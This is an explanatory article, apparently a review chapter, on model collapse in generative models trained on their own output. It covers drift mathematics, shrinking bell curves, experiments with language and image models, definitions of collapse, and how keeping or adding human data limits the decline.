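A simple measure of the die's diversity is the chance that two rolls show different faces:

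V = 1 − Σp²

Here p is the probability of a face, p² is the chance that both rolls show it, and Σ means the sum over all faces. A fair die has V = 1 − 6 × (1/6)² = 0.833. A die that always lands on the same face has V = 0.

We can picture the N recorded results as N slips of paper. Rolling the new die is the same as drawing a slip at random, reading it and putting it back. Two draws pick the same slip with probability 1/N, and then they match. Otherwise they pick two separate rolls of the old die, which differ with the old probability V. Each round therefore multiplies V by (1 − 1/N) on average. The table shows the expected diversity.

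| Rolls per round | Start | After 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.833 | 0.750 | 0.291 | 0.00002 |
| 100 | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.754 | 0.305 |
| 1,000 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 0.825 | 0.754 |

With ten rolls, any given face has a chance of (5/6)¹⁰, or 16 per cent, of not coming up. On average, about one of the six faces is missing after the first round. The new die gives a missing face a probability of zero, so further rolls can't bring it back. With 1,000 rolls, the chance of missing a given face in the first round is about 1 in 10⁷⁹.

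This process has no bias against rare items. Riis (2026) points out in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* that the expected frequency of every item stays the same from one generation to the next. A face that has dropped to 2 per cent still has a 2 per cent chance of appearing on each roll and may recover, but a face at zero cannot. Eventually only one face is left, and each face's chance of being the survivor equals its original probability. In the bird example, "sparrow" would be the last one left in 60 per cent of runs and "hoopoe" in 1 per cent.

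Biologists have studied the same process for about a century. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (Gilestro, 2026) shows that it matches the standard model of genetic drift, in which gene variants vanish from a small population by chance. The paper compares it to rare surnames dying out in small villages.

Diversity declines slowly when samples are large. It is expected to halve in about 0.69 × N rounds, or 693 rounds for N = 1,000. With trillions of words per round, overall diversity would last longer than anyone is likely to keep training models. Rare words are less safe, because a word's survival depends on how many times it occurs, however large the rest of the data is. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, proved that a word that occurs c times in the original data has at least a 1 − e^(−c/k) chance of surviving k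 rounds. A word that occurs 100 times has a better than 99 per cent chance of lasting 20 rounds. A word that occurs only once, like "hoopoe", may not survive the first round.

In *First-Extinction Law for Resampling Processes*, Benati, Londei and colleagues (2025) derived a formula for when repeated sampling first loses one of the possible outcomes. The expected time grows in proportion to the number of samples per round. In one simulation with 100 possible outcomes and a million samples per round, the first outcome disappeared after 46 rounds on average, as the formula predicted. They then repeatedly retrained a small neural network on its own predictions about sequences of 30 symbols, with 100,000 samples per round. The first symbol disappeared after about 311 rounds on average, and the spread of times across 100 repetitions also fitted the formula.

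These figures count single symbols, so they may understate the risk of losing information in language. A fact can consist entirely of common words and still appear in only one article. Riis illustrates something similar with a simple model that predicts each word from the two before it, trained on Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction. As the model relearned from its own text, rare combinations disappeared before the words in them did. It then had to predict from shorter contexts, and its prose became more generic.

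### The shrinking bell curve

Many quantities, such as height, vary continuously, so there is no fixed list of values to lose. Suppose the heights in a population follow a bell curve with a mean of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A program measures n people, calculates the mean and the variance (the square of the standard deviation), and generates n artificial heights from a bell curve with that mean and variance. It then fits a new curve to only the artificial heights, generates n more from that curve, and keeps repeating the process.

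Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor. With the usual formula for estimating variance, this factor averages 1, so the average variance over many runs of the loop never changes. But in a typical run, the variance still shrinks towards zero. Suppose, for example, the factor were either 1.5 or 0.5, with equal chances. Its average is 1, but one round of each leaves 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 of the variance. A run with 50 of each would keep less than a millionth of it. A few exceptional runs, in which the variance becomes enormous, keep the average up.

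In the actual loop the factor is usually close to 1, so the decline is slower. For n = 100, the standard deviation in a typical run falls from 10 cm to about 6 cm after 100 rounds, and to less than a millimetre after 1,000. Suresh and colleagues proved that the spread tends to zero with probability 1, and that the time this takes grows roughly in proportion to n.

The mean moves as well. In each round, the sample's mean differs from the current curve's mean by a random amount, and the next curve is centred on the sample's mean. The program eventually produces people who are all nearly the same height, and that height is usually not 170 cm.

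Shumailov and colleagues state this as a theorem about the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one curve into the other. They prove that its expected square grows without limit while the variance tends to zero. For two bell curves in one dimension, with μ₀ and σ₀ as the original mean and standard deviation and μₜ and σₜ as their values after t rounds, the squared distance is

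(μₜ − μ₀)² + (σₜ − σ₀)²

The expected size of each part follows in a few steps.

- **The means.** Each round moves the mean by a random step whose expected square is σ₀²/n, since the average variance stays at σ₀². The steps are as likely to go up as down, so their expected squares simply add up. After t rounds the total is tσ₀²/n, which grows without limit.
- **The spreads.** Multiplied out, this part is σₜ² − 2σ₀σₜ + σ₀². The expected value of σₜ² stays at σ₀², while the expected value of σₜ tends to zero. The middle term therefore vanishes, and the total tends to σ₀² + σ₀² = 2σ₀².

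*Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) uses the same split to criticise the theorem, but gives the limit of the part for the spreads as 0. This appears to be a mistake, because even in a single run, where σₜ tends to zero, that part tends to σ₀². The paper's main point still holds after the correction. The expected value of that part tends to 2σ₀², a fixed limit, so only the wandering mean can make the expected distance grow for ever. The loss of the tails, which is what most people mean by model collapse, does not cause that growth.

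The infinite expected distance is an average over all runs, and rare, extreme runs dominate it. In each run, the mean moves less at each step as the curve narrows, and Suresh and colleagues show that it settles at some finite value. For large n, half of all runs end within about 0.8 original standard deviations of the true mean, which is 8 cm in the example. A typical run ends with a narrow spike a moderate distance from the truth, which is still a useless model of human height.

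### What processing can and cannot add

A theorem called the data-processing inequality seems to support premise 3, that nothing in the process restores lost information. Suppose the world, X, influences what people write, Y, and a model turns that writing into new text, Z. If the model learns about the world only through Y, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

*I* stands for mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The new text cannot contain more information about the world than the human text did. If nobody recorded which birds visited the garden yesterday, rewriting the text will not recover that fact. But the inequality allows the two sides to be equal, so it does not prove that each copy loses information.

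It also ignores the effort of working out what the data implies. In an example from Zenil and colleagues, a learner has to find the position of the single 1 in a list of zeros. If the list has eight positions, it contains 3 bits of information about the answer. A learner that has time to check only four positions finds the 1 half the time and gains all 3 bits. The rest of the time it narrows the answer to the other four positions, which is worth 1 bit. On average it gains 2 bits, and with more time it gains the third from the same list. Chiang's file of a million sums is similar, since a program that works out the rules of arithmetic from it learns nothing new about the world.

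Finzi, Qiu and colleagues argue in *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) that this makes the inequality a poor guide to the value of synthetic data. AlphaZero learned chess and other board games from only the rules and games against itself, and became better than any human player. The rules and the learning method take little space to write down, so in the theorem's terms the finished program contains hardly any new information. But for anyone with limited computing power, having a short description of the method is very different from having the result of running it for thousands of hours.

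More computation does not always produce data worth learning from. Finzi and colleagues tested this with rows of 64 cells that switch on or off according to their neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row after 48 steps under three different rules, each requiring the same amount of computation. The first rule produced a pattern so simple that the model mastered it quickly and learned little. The second produced a result that was effectively random to the model, which learned nothing useful. The third produced complicated but partly predictable patterns, and the model kept learning from them for a long time.

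They also question whether a model that matches a distribution can learn only what its source knew. The writer of a murder mystery can choose the culprit first and plant the clues afterwards, but a model that predicts the name on the last page has to infer it from the clues. In their experiments, models learned methods of inference that the program that generated the data never used. This is a good reason to expect a model to learn more from human books than their writers put in. The reason is weaker when a model copies another language model of the same kind, because the earlier model has already computed the probabilities that its successor has to match.

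### What the mathematics assumes

The die and bell curve examples both assume pure replacement, with a fixed number of independent samples in each round. Nobody adds outside data or chooses which outputs to keep. Later sections cover those cases.

The calculations also treat a model as a plain record of frequencies, which gives zero probability to anything missing from its data. Neural networks instead give some probability to every possible next word, so an item that drops out of the data can come back. Gilestro compared trained networks with the exact process and found that they departed from it in both directions. Networks that generated sequences gave some probability to items they had never seen and collapsed more slowly than the formula predicts. A network that generated images of handwritten digits favoured its most common outputs and, without real data, went from thirty kinds of image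 to one within fifteen generations.

Spreading probability in this way can also hide a loss. Suppose a model gives every bird a small probability, including "hoopoe", which it never saw in its training sentences. It may occasionally write "hoopoe", so a count of surviving words would show nothing missing. But if it writes "ostrich" just as often, it has lost the information that hoopoes visit the garden and ostriches don't. Gilestro therefore scores such networks by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true distribution and the model's, which rises when the proportions are wrong even if every item is present.

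## What happened when models were trained on their own output

Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly trained neural networks on their own output to test whether they decline as the simple mathematical cases predict. Most used small models and replaced all the training data with model output each round. Something got worse in nearly all of these experiments, but what got worse and how fast varied widely.

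### From church towers to jackrabbits

Shumailov and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *Nature* in July 2024. They used OPT-125M, a language model from Meta with 125 million weights, which is tiny by current standards. To reduce costs, they fine-tuned it instead of training it from scratch. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller collection of text, in this case a set of Wikipedia articles called wikitext-2. This lowered the model's perplexity on such articles from 115 to 34, so it had learned a lot from the real text.

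The researchers then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, gave the model each block, and had it write the next 64. This produced an artificial collection as large as the original, and a perfect model would have reproduced the original exactly. They fine-tuned the next model on this text, had it write a new collection, and continued to generation 9. They ran the chain five times. They also used real articles to pick the best-performing model as the base for later generations, and they note that the decline could be steeper otherwise.

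Models trained without any of the original data got worse by 20 to 28 points of perplexity. In a second version, the researchers added a random tenth of the original data at every generation, and the models got only slightly worse. But these models also made ten passes over their training data instead of five, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the original data.

Even if perplexity rose by 28 points, it would be about 62, far better than the model's score of 115 before it was fine-tuned on the articles. On this test, the later models were worse than the first fine-tuned model but still better than the one Meta released. Shumailov and colleagues say that a model can learn some of the task from generated text.

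The sample text in the paper gives a harsher impression. The prompt was about who designed the towers of English parish churches. Generation 0 continued with revival architecture, and generation 1 placed a St Peter's Basilica in Buenos Aires. Generation 5 produced a long list of languages, and by generation 9 the text had become a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Training on its own output did not cause all of the model's errors, though, because the text was poor from the start. Generation 0 described an 18th-century church that "dates from the late 19th century".

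Small language models often get stuck repeating a phrase, and the jackrabbit text looks like an example of this. To test whether repetition caused the decline, the researchers penalised it. The models then avoided repeats by writing less suitable text, the next models learned from that text, and perplexity was twice as high as in the original experiment.

Shumailov and colleagues also had the first fine-tuned model score the text of every later generation. Over time, this model found more and more of the passages very likely, but a small share became passages it would practically never have written. Repeated training on model output was therefore both narrowing the text and adding new errors. They call the loss of rare items "early" collapse. In "late" collapse, the output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually has much less variety.

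### Three loops for images

Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, did the same kind of experiment with pictures and first posted their results in July 2023. MAD stands for Model Autophagy Disorder, a name they chose by analogy with mad cow disease, which spread through cattle feed made from other cattle. They used one model that generates photographs of faces and another that generates handwritten digits. They trained every generation from scratch, so earlier models could influence later ones only through their pictures.

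Their first loop used only synthetic images. The faces developed a faint cross-hatched pattern, which grew stronger with each generation and was obvious by the fifth. The digits were illegible by the tenth. The researchers also tried setting the model to favour its most typical output, as developers often do because it looks better. The digits then stayed legible, but by generation 10 the model was drawing almost the same ten digits every time. The setting preserved quality but reduced variety, as a low temperature does in a language model.

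In the second loop, every generation also trained on the original real images. The same faults appeared more slowly, and the researchers concluded that a fixed set of real data only delays the decline.

In the third loop, which added new real images at each generation, quality and variety did not keep falling as long as there were enough new images. The models settled at a level that depended on the mix of real and synthetic images, not on how good the first model had been. In simulations with bell curves, a modest amount of synthetic data even improved the results, because it carried over information from real samples used to train earlier generations. Too much made them worse, and the safe amount shrank when sampling was biased towards typical output. The paper's warning that future models are "doomed" to decline applies only "without enough fresh real data", a condition that people often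 leave out when they quote it.

### A control group

Continued training can make a model worse, whatever the data. To separate this effect from the effect of synthetic text, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, compared two chains of models. In one, each generation continued training only on text that its predecessor had written. In the other, it trained on the same amount of fresh human text. They ran both chains for five generations with Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights, and Gemma-2-2B, which has about two billion.

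By generation 5, the self-trained Pythia's perplexity on unseen human text was 2.13 times that of its control. For Gemma, the ratio was 1.46. The Pythia control trained only on human writing, but its perplexity still rose from 23.2 to about 30. The self-trained Pythia must have reached about 64, which is 2.75 times the starting value. Without the control, the whole increase would have seemed to come from the synthetic text. Gemma's control improved. The researchers ran each chain only once, so it is unknown how much these ratios would vary between runs.

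They also examined the models with sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. An autoencoder fitted to the original Pythia worked less well on each later generation. After the researchers refitted it, simple classifiers using all the features could still recognise the tested concepts about as well as in the control, but classifiers limited to the few most useful features did worse. For those concepts, Pythia had apparently kept the information but spread it over more features. Gemma did not show this consistently. A model whose perplexity has risen can therefore still represent much of the information it had learned, even if it is said to have "collapsed".

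### Which parts of language go first

Perplexity does not show what has changed in the text. Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It*, counted 17 features of style and grammar over ten rounds of self-training in five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion weights. In each round, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them.

The smallest model, GPT-2, changed as follows between generation 0 and generation 10.

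| Feature | Change in frequency |
|---|---|
| Connectives such as "however" and "moreover" | +126% |
| Hedges such as "perhaps" | +44% |
| Dashes | +29% |
| Subjunctives | −53% |
| Passive verbs | −56% |
| Parentheses | −57% |
| Question marks | −92% |
| Exclamation marks | −99% |

The text came to look more complex. Average word length rose from 4.9 to 6.2 letters, and a standard measure of sentence complexity rose by 45 per cent. A typical sentence from the later stages begins "However, some argue that while some experts are taking steps". Liu argues that models lose grammar that needs several linked choices, such as a question or a passive, more easily than words that can go anywhere in a sentence. Across all five models, this "structural depth" was a better predictor of which features declined than their initial frequency was, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.23 respectively. When Liu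 fine-tuned a model on human text instead, the pattern disappeared.

The study's title and GPT-2 figures suggest a more general loss than the other models showed. In Pythia-2.8B, the largest model, the simple surface features more than quadrupled on average, while the deeper ones hardly changed. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks became more common and parentheses increased by 723 per cent. For GPT-2 alone, the link between depth and decline was not statistically significant. Exclamation marks fell furthest even though they need no grammar, so Liu had to add a second factor to explain them. Of the study's two main findings, the growth of stock phrases has better support.

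Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, tested whether language passed down a chain of models becomes more regular, as it usually does in experiments with people. In those experiments, one person learns a small made-up language, the next learns it from that person's answers, and so on. The language becomes more regular because irregular parts are harder to pass on. The researchers used LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have seven billion weights each, ran ten generations of 50,000 passages, and repeated each condition five times. They fine-tuned the same original model at every generation, so only the text passed down the chain.

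Irregular verb forms in English fell by 43 per cent. By generation 3 the models wrote "wringed" instead of "wrung", while the much more common "went" mostly survived to the end. The researchers also measured how much variety remained among 50 grammatical constructions. The rarest quarter kept 32 per cent of its original variety, compared with 88 per cent for the most common quarter. Constructions that depend on context, such as rhetorical questions, disappeared early, and plain sentences with a subject, verb and object lasted longest.

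One measure was how consistently a model expressed similar meanings in similar sentence structures, for instance by always naming the giver first, then the gift, then the recipient. LLaMA-2's score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 by generation 3, which researchers could have reported as an improvement if they had stopped there, but it fell to 0.31 by generation 10. Human text scored 0.43.

The score may have risen because the first rounds removed errors from messy web text. To test this, the researchers repeated the experiment with artificial starting text that had no irregularities. The score still rose, but only from 0.52 to 0.54, before falling to 0.33. This is weak evidence for the rise but good evidence for the later fall. Discarding a random 30 per cent of the text each round made no difference. When a larger model chose the worst 30 per cent to discard, the score finished at 0.48, which is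 relevant to premise 3 and to what can restore lost information.

The two studies disagree about how well a construction's frequency predicts how long it will survive. Guo and colleagues found that frequency was a good predictor, with a correlation of 0.73, while Liu found that it was a weak one. The studies counted different things, and rare constructions are often complicated too, so neither study can fully separate the effects of rarity and complexity. Both found that irregular past tenses declined.

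### A fault in the random numbers

Some of the fastest declines in the literature may come from how software handles random numbers. A language model picks its words using random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) examined vLLM, a program that many researchers use to run language models. If a researcher sets one seed for a whole batch of passages, vLLM uses the same series of random numbers for every passage.

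Suppose the fifth number in the series makes the model more likely to pick "crow". It will do this for the fifth word of thousands of passages, wherever "crow" is at all plausible. The next model learns that "crow" is common in that position. If the researcher keeps the same seed, the same number makes "crow" more likely again, and the effect grows with each generation.

Liu and Han measured the share of four-word sequences in the output that were unique. For StableLM-2-1.6B, the share fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations when the random seed stayed the same. When they changed the seed each generation, it ended at 0.95, and when every passage had its own seed, it stayed above 0.99. They found signs of the same fault in the released data of a published study that used a much larger model, Gemma-2-27B.

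Self-training was still harmful with separate seeds. Five of the eight models tested drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent within three generations even though their word sequences remained varied. Reused seeds also can't explain the jackrabbits, because that text came from beam search, which does not depend on random draws. But readers should check how a study set its seeds before believing a very rapid loss of variety.

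### Eight meanings of "collapse"

The experiments measured different outcomes, and researchers have called nearly all of these outcomes "model collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of the term in 28 papers on the subject. Three concern rising error, four concern a distribution that changes shape, and one concerns smaller improvements from additional data.

| Kind | What counts as collapse | Example |
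|---|---|---|
| Rising error | Error on real data rises sharply, with no agreed threshold | Possibly Pythia-160M, at 2.13 times its control |
| Rising error | Error rises at all | Gemma-2-2B, at 1.46 times its control |
| Rising error | Error grows without limit | The average distance from the truth in the bell-curve loop |
| Deformed distribution | Variety shrinks towards zero | The width of the bell curve |
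| Deformed distribution | Whole groups vanish or merge | Ten handwritten digits that blur into one cluster |
| Deformed distribution | Rare items vanish | Rhetorical questions in LLaMA-2's text |
| Deformed distribution | Things appear that the real data never contained | Blue-tailed jackrabbits |
| Lower returns | More data helps less than it would if it were all real | A model that stops improving as its data grows |

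The OPT experiment counts as collapse under some of these definitions and not others. According to Schaeffer and colleagues' analysis of the 2023 version of the study, perplexity rose at first, then fell, and levelled off at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's. If the first model scored 34, that is between 38 and 51, so the reported loss of 20 to 28 points presumably describes the worst generations. The rise in error meets the loosest definition of collapse, but not a stricter one that requires error to grow without limit. Shumailov and colleagues also called it collapse because later models produced text that the first would never have produced.

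Schaeffer and colleagues also say that the result does not show a loss of rare items. This is less convincing, because average perplexity can hide worse performance on rare items. The later models also increasingly produced text that was most likely under the first model, as one would expect if rare items were disappearing.

Researchers agreed on the numbers from the face images but disagreed openly about what they showed. In the loop that kept the real photographs, the distance between generated and real faces doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. Alemohammad and colleagues treated this as collapse because the images had got worse. Another team, led by Matthias Gerstgrasser, took the same graph as evidence that keeping the data avoids collapse, by which they meant error that never stops growing. *Position* describes the cause of the dispute correctly, but it is not a neutral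 account, since Schaeffer was also on Gerstgrasser's team.

Which definition matters depends on the question. Someone who wants to use the face generator will care that its pictures are twice as far from real photographs, even if the distance is finite. But the "opposite of the singularity" argument depends on the losses adding up, which is premise 2. If they level off, self-training makes a model worse only by a fixed amount.

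Some changes are hard to call better or worse. Readers understand "wringed", and human languages lose irregular verbs too. Liu also measured how well GPT-2 predicted its own text, and by that standard it improved, with perplexity falling from 41 to 13. Only a comparison with human writing can show that the model was moving away from it.

The lower-returns definition is the hardest to test because it requires training many models on different amounts of data. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a theoretical result of this kind, called strong model collapse, in which as little as 0.1 per cent of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training data grows. The model's error approaches a floor rather than rising, and how much this matters depends on how high the floor is. Common Crawl passed 0.1 per cent AI text long ago, and models trained on such data have kept improving, so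 any floor must so far have been low enough for other advances to outweigh it.

### Variety that models lose without a loop

People often complain that chatbots all sound alike. Most of this similarity probably comes from the tuning that follows basic training, rather than from model collapse. Developers tune a chatbot on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies, which pushes the model towards the kind of answer that raters like. This can narrow the output in a single round, without any text from an earlier model.

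In the garden-bird example, raters might prefer the safe answer, so the tuned chatbot would answer "sparrow" nearly every time. The version before tuning still answers "hoopoe" 1 per cent of the time, and the developer can go back to that version. In a self-training loop, "hoopoe" has disappeared from the next model's training data, and an earlier version helps only if someone has kept it.

Other researchers had already found that ordinary machine-written text contains unusually many connectives, hedges and dashes, the same features that became more common in Liu's loop. So a chatbot that says "moreover" too often may have gone through many generations of training on its own output, or none. Telling which would require comparing successive generations with the same tuning and the same prompts. Companies change their tuning with almost every release, so a loss of variety between two versions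 of a commercial chatbot is weak evidence of collapse.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) makes a similar distinction between collapse and catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill because training on a new one has overwritten it. For example, extra training on computer code can make a model worse at French, even if people wrote all the code.

The effects can still combine. If developers use a tuned chatbot to write training text, the first synthetic generation is already narrower than the human data. In the image experiments, variety fell faster when the models favoured typical pictures, which suggests that later generations of text would also narrow faster. Schaeffer and colleagues consider the narrowing already happening in today's models more pressing than catastrophic forms of collapse, and think it receives too little attention.

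### From small models to the largest ones

The language models above had between 124 million and seven billion weights, apart from the one behind the faulty Gemma data. The largest systems have hundreds of billions or more. Shumailov and colleagues wrote that they could easily repeat their experiment with larger models trained from scratch, but chose not to because of the carbon emissions.

Larger models may decline either less or more than smaller ones, so it isn't safe to assume that the problem goes away with size. Gemma-2-2B declined less than the much smaller Pythia-160M, but the two differ in many other ways. In Liu's study, the difference between simple and deep features was clearest in the largest model. *Context Collapse* and Xie and Hu both report the theoretical finding that larger models can suffer more from synthetic data because they have more capacity to learn its small flaws.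 According to *Context Collapse*, this applies up to the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly.

The amount of text differs even more than the size. Liu's models trained on about 768,000 tokens per generation. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion, roughly 20 million times as many. Sampling error does damage more slowly when there is more text, so the speed of decline in these experiments is a poor guide to the speed in a large system. More text does not reduce the other errors. If a model writes "moreover" too often, a bigger sample of its writing will contain the same excess.

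Nearly all the language experiments also relied on fine-tuning, whereas a company that builds a new model from scratch starts without pretrained weights. In the study by Guo and colleagues, every generation started again from a model already trained on human text, and the output still deteriorated. Fine-tuning might therefore understate the deterioration in a closed loop where each model is trained from scratch, as in the image experiments.

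Ten generations may be too few to show the long-term trend. The early rise in Guo's study shows that an experiment with few generations can give the wrong answer, and the plateau in the OPT study shows that a steep early decline may not continue. Ten may also be too many to reflect what would happen in practice, because a large company would need years to complete ten successive rounds of basic training and would notice a change as big as the one from church towers to jackrabbits long before the tenth.

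Full replacement is the least realistic part of the design. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that when a model finishes training, "the entire internet is not deleted". Researchers who use replacement generally know this. Gupte and colleagues chose it because mixing human and synthetic text would have made it harder to tell which one caused a change. That is a good reason for a laboratory test, but the results therefore describe a closed loop, which no company is known to run for its basic training.

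The closest evidence from larger-scale training covers only one round of training on model output. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that web text rephrased by a model, mixed with natural text, did not make models worse at foreseeable scales. Training on machine-written textbooks did produce patterns like those in the collapse literature. This fits the earlier point that a model loses less when it rephrases a page than when it writes from memory.

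Premise 2 is well supported for small models trained in closed loops, though the losses sometimes level off. There is good reason to expect the same kinds of damage in the largest systems under the same conditions, but there is no reliable estimate of how quickly it would come. None of these studies trained a large language model from scratch over several generations on the mixture of old human text, new human text and machine-generated text that developers actually have.

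## Whether keeping human data stops the decline

Premise 3 is that nothing in the process restores the lost information. Developers who keep their old training data can restore that information by training the next model on the original data again. Most of the experiments that showed a decline did not keep the original data.

### Replacing the data or adding to it

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared two ways of choosing training data for each new model, replacement and accumulation. Replacement uses only the newest model's text, while accumulation adds that text to all the earlier training data, including the original data. They trained small language models of 9 to 125 million weights from scratch in every generation. The original data was TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of very simple children's stories.

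The models got steadily worse at predicting the original kind of story under replacement, but stayed level or improved under accumulation. In the third generation, the largest model with accumulated data wrote about a crab that finds a smooth shell and takes it to a safe place. Its counterpart under replacement wrote about a mother who explains that golf sounds special because of a "line of lumber".

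Accumulation also gives later models more text, which could have explained the difference. To test this, the researchers replaced the old data with synthetic collections that grew just as fast. Those models still got worse, though more slowly, so the older data must have helped in some way other than adding more text.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data in this experiment was machine-made. Keeping this fixed original dataset protected the later models, even though humans didn't write it.

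The team repeated the comparison with two other kinds of data. One model generated three-dimensional shapes of drug molecules. Under replacement, its error jumped in the first synthetic generation and then hardly changed, while under accumulation the error stayed roughly constant for eight generations. Another model generated faces. Under replacement, it eventually produced almost the same face every time. Under accumulation, the decline was slower, but the error still rose slowly and the faces lost details such as glasses.

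### Why old data limits the error

To see why keeping human data helps, suppose a program estimates the average height of a population from 100 people. Its estimate differs from the true average by some random amount, and we can call the expected square of that difference one unit of error.

Under replacement, the program averages only the 100 artificial heights from the previous round. Each round adds another random miss of the same typical size, as in the earlier bell-curve example, so after *n* generations the error is *n* units.

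Under accumulation, the second estimate averages the 100 real heights and the 100 artificial ones. The new batch is half of the data, so its random miss moves the estimate only half as far and adds a quarter of a unit. In the third generation the new batch is a third of the data and adds a ninth. The total is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

This sum never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same bound for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs. The table compares the error after ten and a hundred generations, assuming each batch has many more data points than the model has inputs.

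| Training data in generation *n* | After 10 | After 100 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest synthetic batch only, always the same size | 10 | 100 | Grows without limit |
| Newest synthetic batch only, *n* times the original size | 2.93 | 5.19 | Grows without limit, but slowly |
| The original data and all synthetic batches | 1.55 | 1.63 | Levels off at 1.64 |
| The same total amount, all real | 0.10 | 0.01 | Falls to zero |

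A loop can even do without the original data if its synthetic batches grow fast enough. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) proves this for a broad class of estimation problems. In the height example, batches of 1, 4, 9 and 16 times the original size would give the same sum as accumulation. But by the tenth generation, the program would need a batch a hundred times the original size.

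The bound of 1.64 depends on random misses being as likely to go up as down. If the program instead adds a millimetre to every height it generates, then after ten generations replacement has pushed the estimate up by 9 mm, and accumulation has pushed it up by 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10, or about 1.9 mm. The error under accumulation grows more slowly but has no upper limit, and after a thousand generations it reaches 6.5 mm. Writing at a low temperature also pushes every generation in the same direction, so the bound doesn't cover it. In the story experiment, accumulation worked at a temperature of 0.3 as well as at 1, but only over a few generations. A consistent bias might also be why the faces kept getting worse.

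### Bounded error and weaker gains

The last row of the table is less encouraging. After ten generations of accumulation, the program has ten batches of data and an error of 1.55 units. Ten real batches would have given an error of about 0.10. In this example, the program would have done better to ignore the synthetic data and keep its first estimate, which had an error of 1.

Researchers who think that accumulation has not settled the matter reply with essentially this argument. They study scaling laws, formulas for how a model's error falls as its training data grows. AI companies have relied on such laws for years to decide how much data and computing power to buy, so a change in the law would matter to them even if no model ever got worse.

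*A Tale of Tails* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) works out how the scaling law changes when a model's output lacks the rare items. In its simplest case, a few facts are very common, a great many are rare, and a model gets a fact right if the fact appears at least once in its training data. For one typical degree of rarity, the error after T real examples is T^(−1/3), ignoring constant factors. A million examples then give an error of 0.01 and cover about the 10,000 most common facts.

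A successor that learns only from this model's output never meets the rarer ones. Its error is roughly

T^(−1/3) + 0.01

With a billion synthetic examples, the first part falls to 0.001, but the total is still 0.011, compared with 0.001 for a billion real examples. Each further generation trained on a million examples from the previous one adds about 0.01 to the total.

Adding some real data lets progress resume. If 1 per cent of the examples are real, the error stays near 0.01 until there are about 100 million examples, and then falls again. At a billion examples, the error is about 0.005, the same as the 10 million real examples would achieve alone. The other 990 million add no information about the rare facts. The researchers saw this delay in a small network that learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The delay is clearest for questions with one correct answer, as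 in that task, and weaker where several answers are possible.

A second paper, *Strong Model Collapse* by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), derives the error floor mentioned earlier and gives 1 per cent as an example of a synthetic share that can cause it. The setting is again linear regression. The real data follows one rule, and the synthetic data follows a slightly different one. When there is plenty of data, the error is approximately

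σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the amount of random noise in the data, d the number of inputs, n the number of examples, p the share of the data that is synthetic, and c² the average squared difference between the two rules. More data shrinks the first part but not the second. The results below use σ² = 1, d = 100 and c² = 1.

| Synthetic share | Error with 10,000 examples | Error with 1,000,000 examples | Floor |
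|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0100 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.0101 | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 0.0200 | 0.0101 | 0.01 |

The claim about 1 per cent is true, but the floor is very low because the formula squares the share. A developer with 10,000 examples would never notice the floor. The damage is obvious at 10 per cent.

Two of the paper's assumptions also matter for real systems. The first is that the difference c² stays fixed, but better models should write text closer to the real thing, which would lower the floor. The second is Dohmatob and colleagues' definition of synthetic data as any data whose distribution differs from that of the test data, which includes plenty of human writing. A model meant for medical questions would meet the same kind of floor if a tenth of its training text were confident nonsense about medicine written by people.

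The researchers also tested GPT-2 on mixtures of original stories and stories written by another GPT-2. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed the improvement. The researchers expected the improvement to stop eventually, but the experiment didn't reach that point.

The two groups' results are compatible because the groups measured different things. Gerstgrasser's group held the batch size fixed and asked whether error keeps rising over the generations, which is the question the "opposite of the singularity" argument depends on. Dohmatob's group asked how much each extra example helps. If error levels off at 1.64 units however much synthetic data is added, it doesn't keep rising, but more synthetic data also stops reducing it.

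### How small the outside share can become

Accumulation relies on old data, but developers can also add fresh human text in each generation. The amount needed is smaller than one might expect. Zenil and colleagues describe it with a simple mixture:

Q(t+1) = αP + (1 − α)Q(t)

P is the human distribution, Q(t) is the model's distribution in generation t, and α is the share of the update that comes from outside. Each generation multiplies the gap between Q(t) and P by (1 − α).

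In the garden-bird example, suppose the first model has lost the word "hoopoe", while people still write it 1 per cent of the time. If every generation takes a tenth of its data from people, 35 per cent of the gap between the model and people is left after ten generations. The model then writes "hoopoe" 0.65 per cent of the time, and it eventually gets back to 1 per cent.

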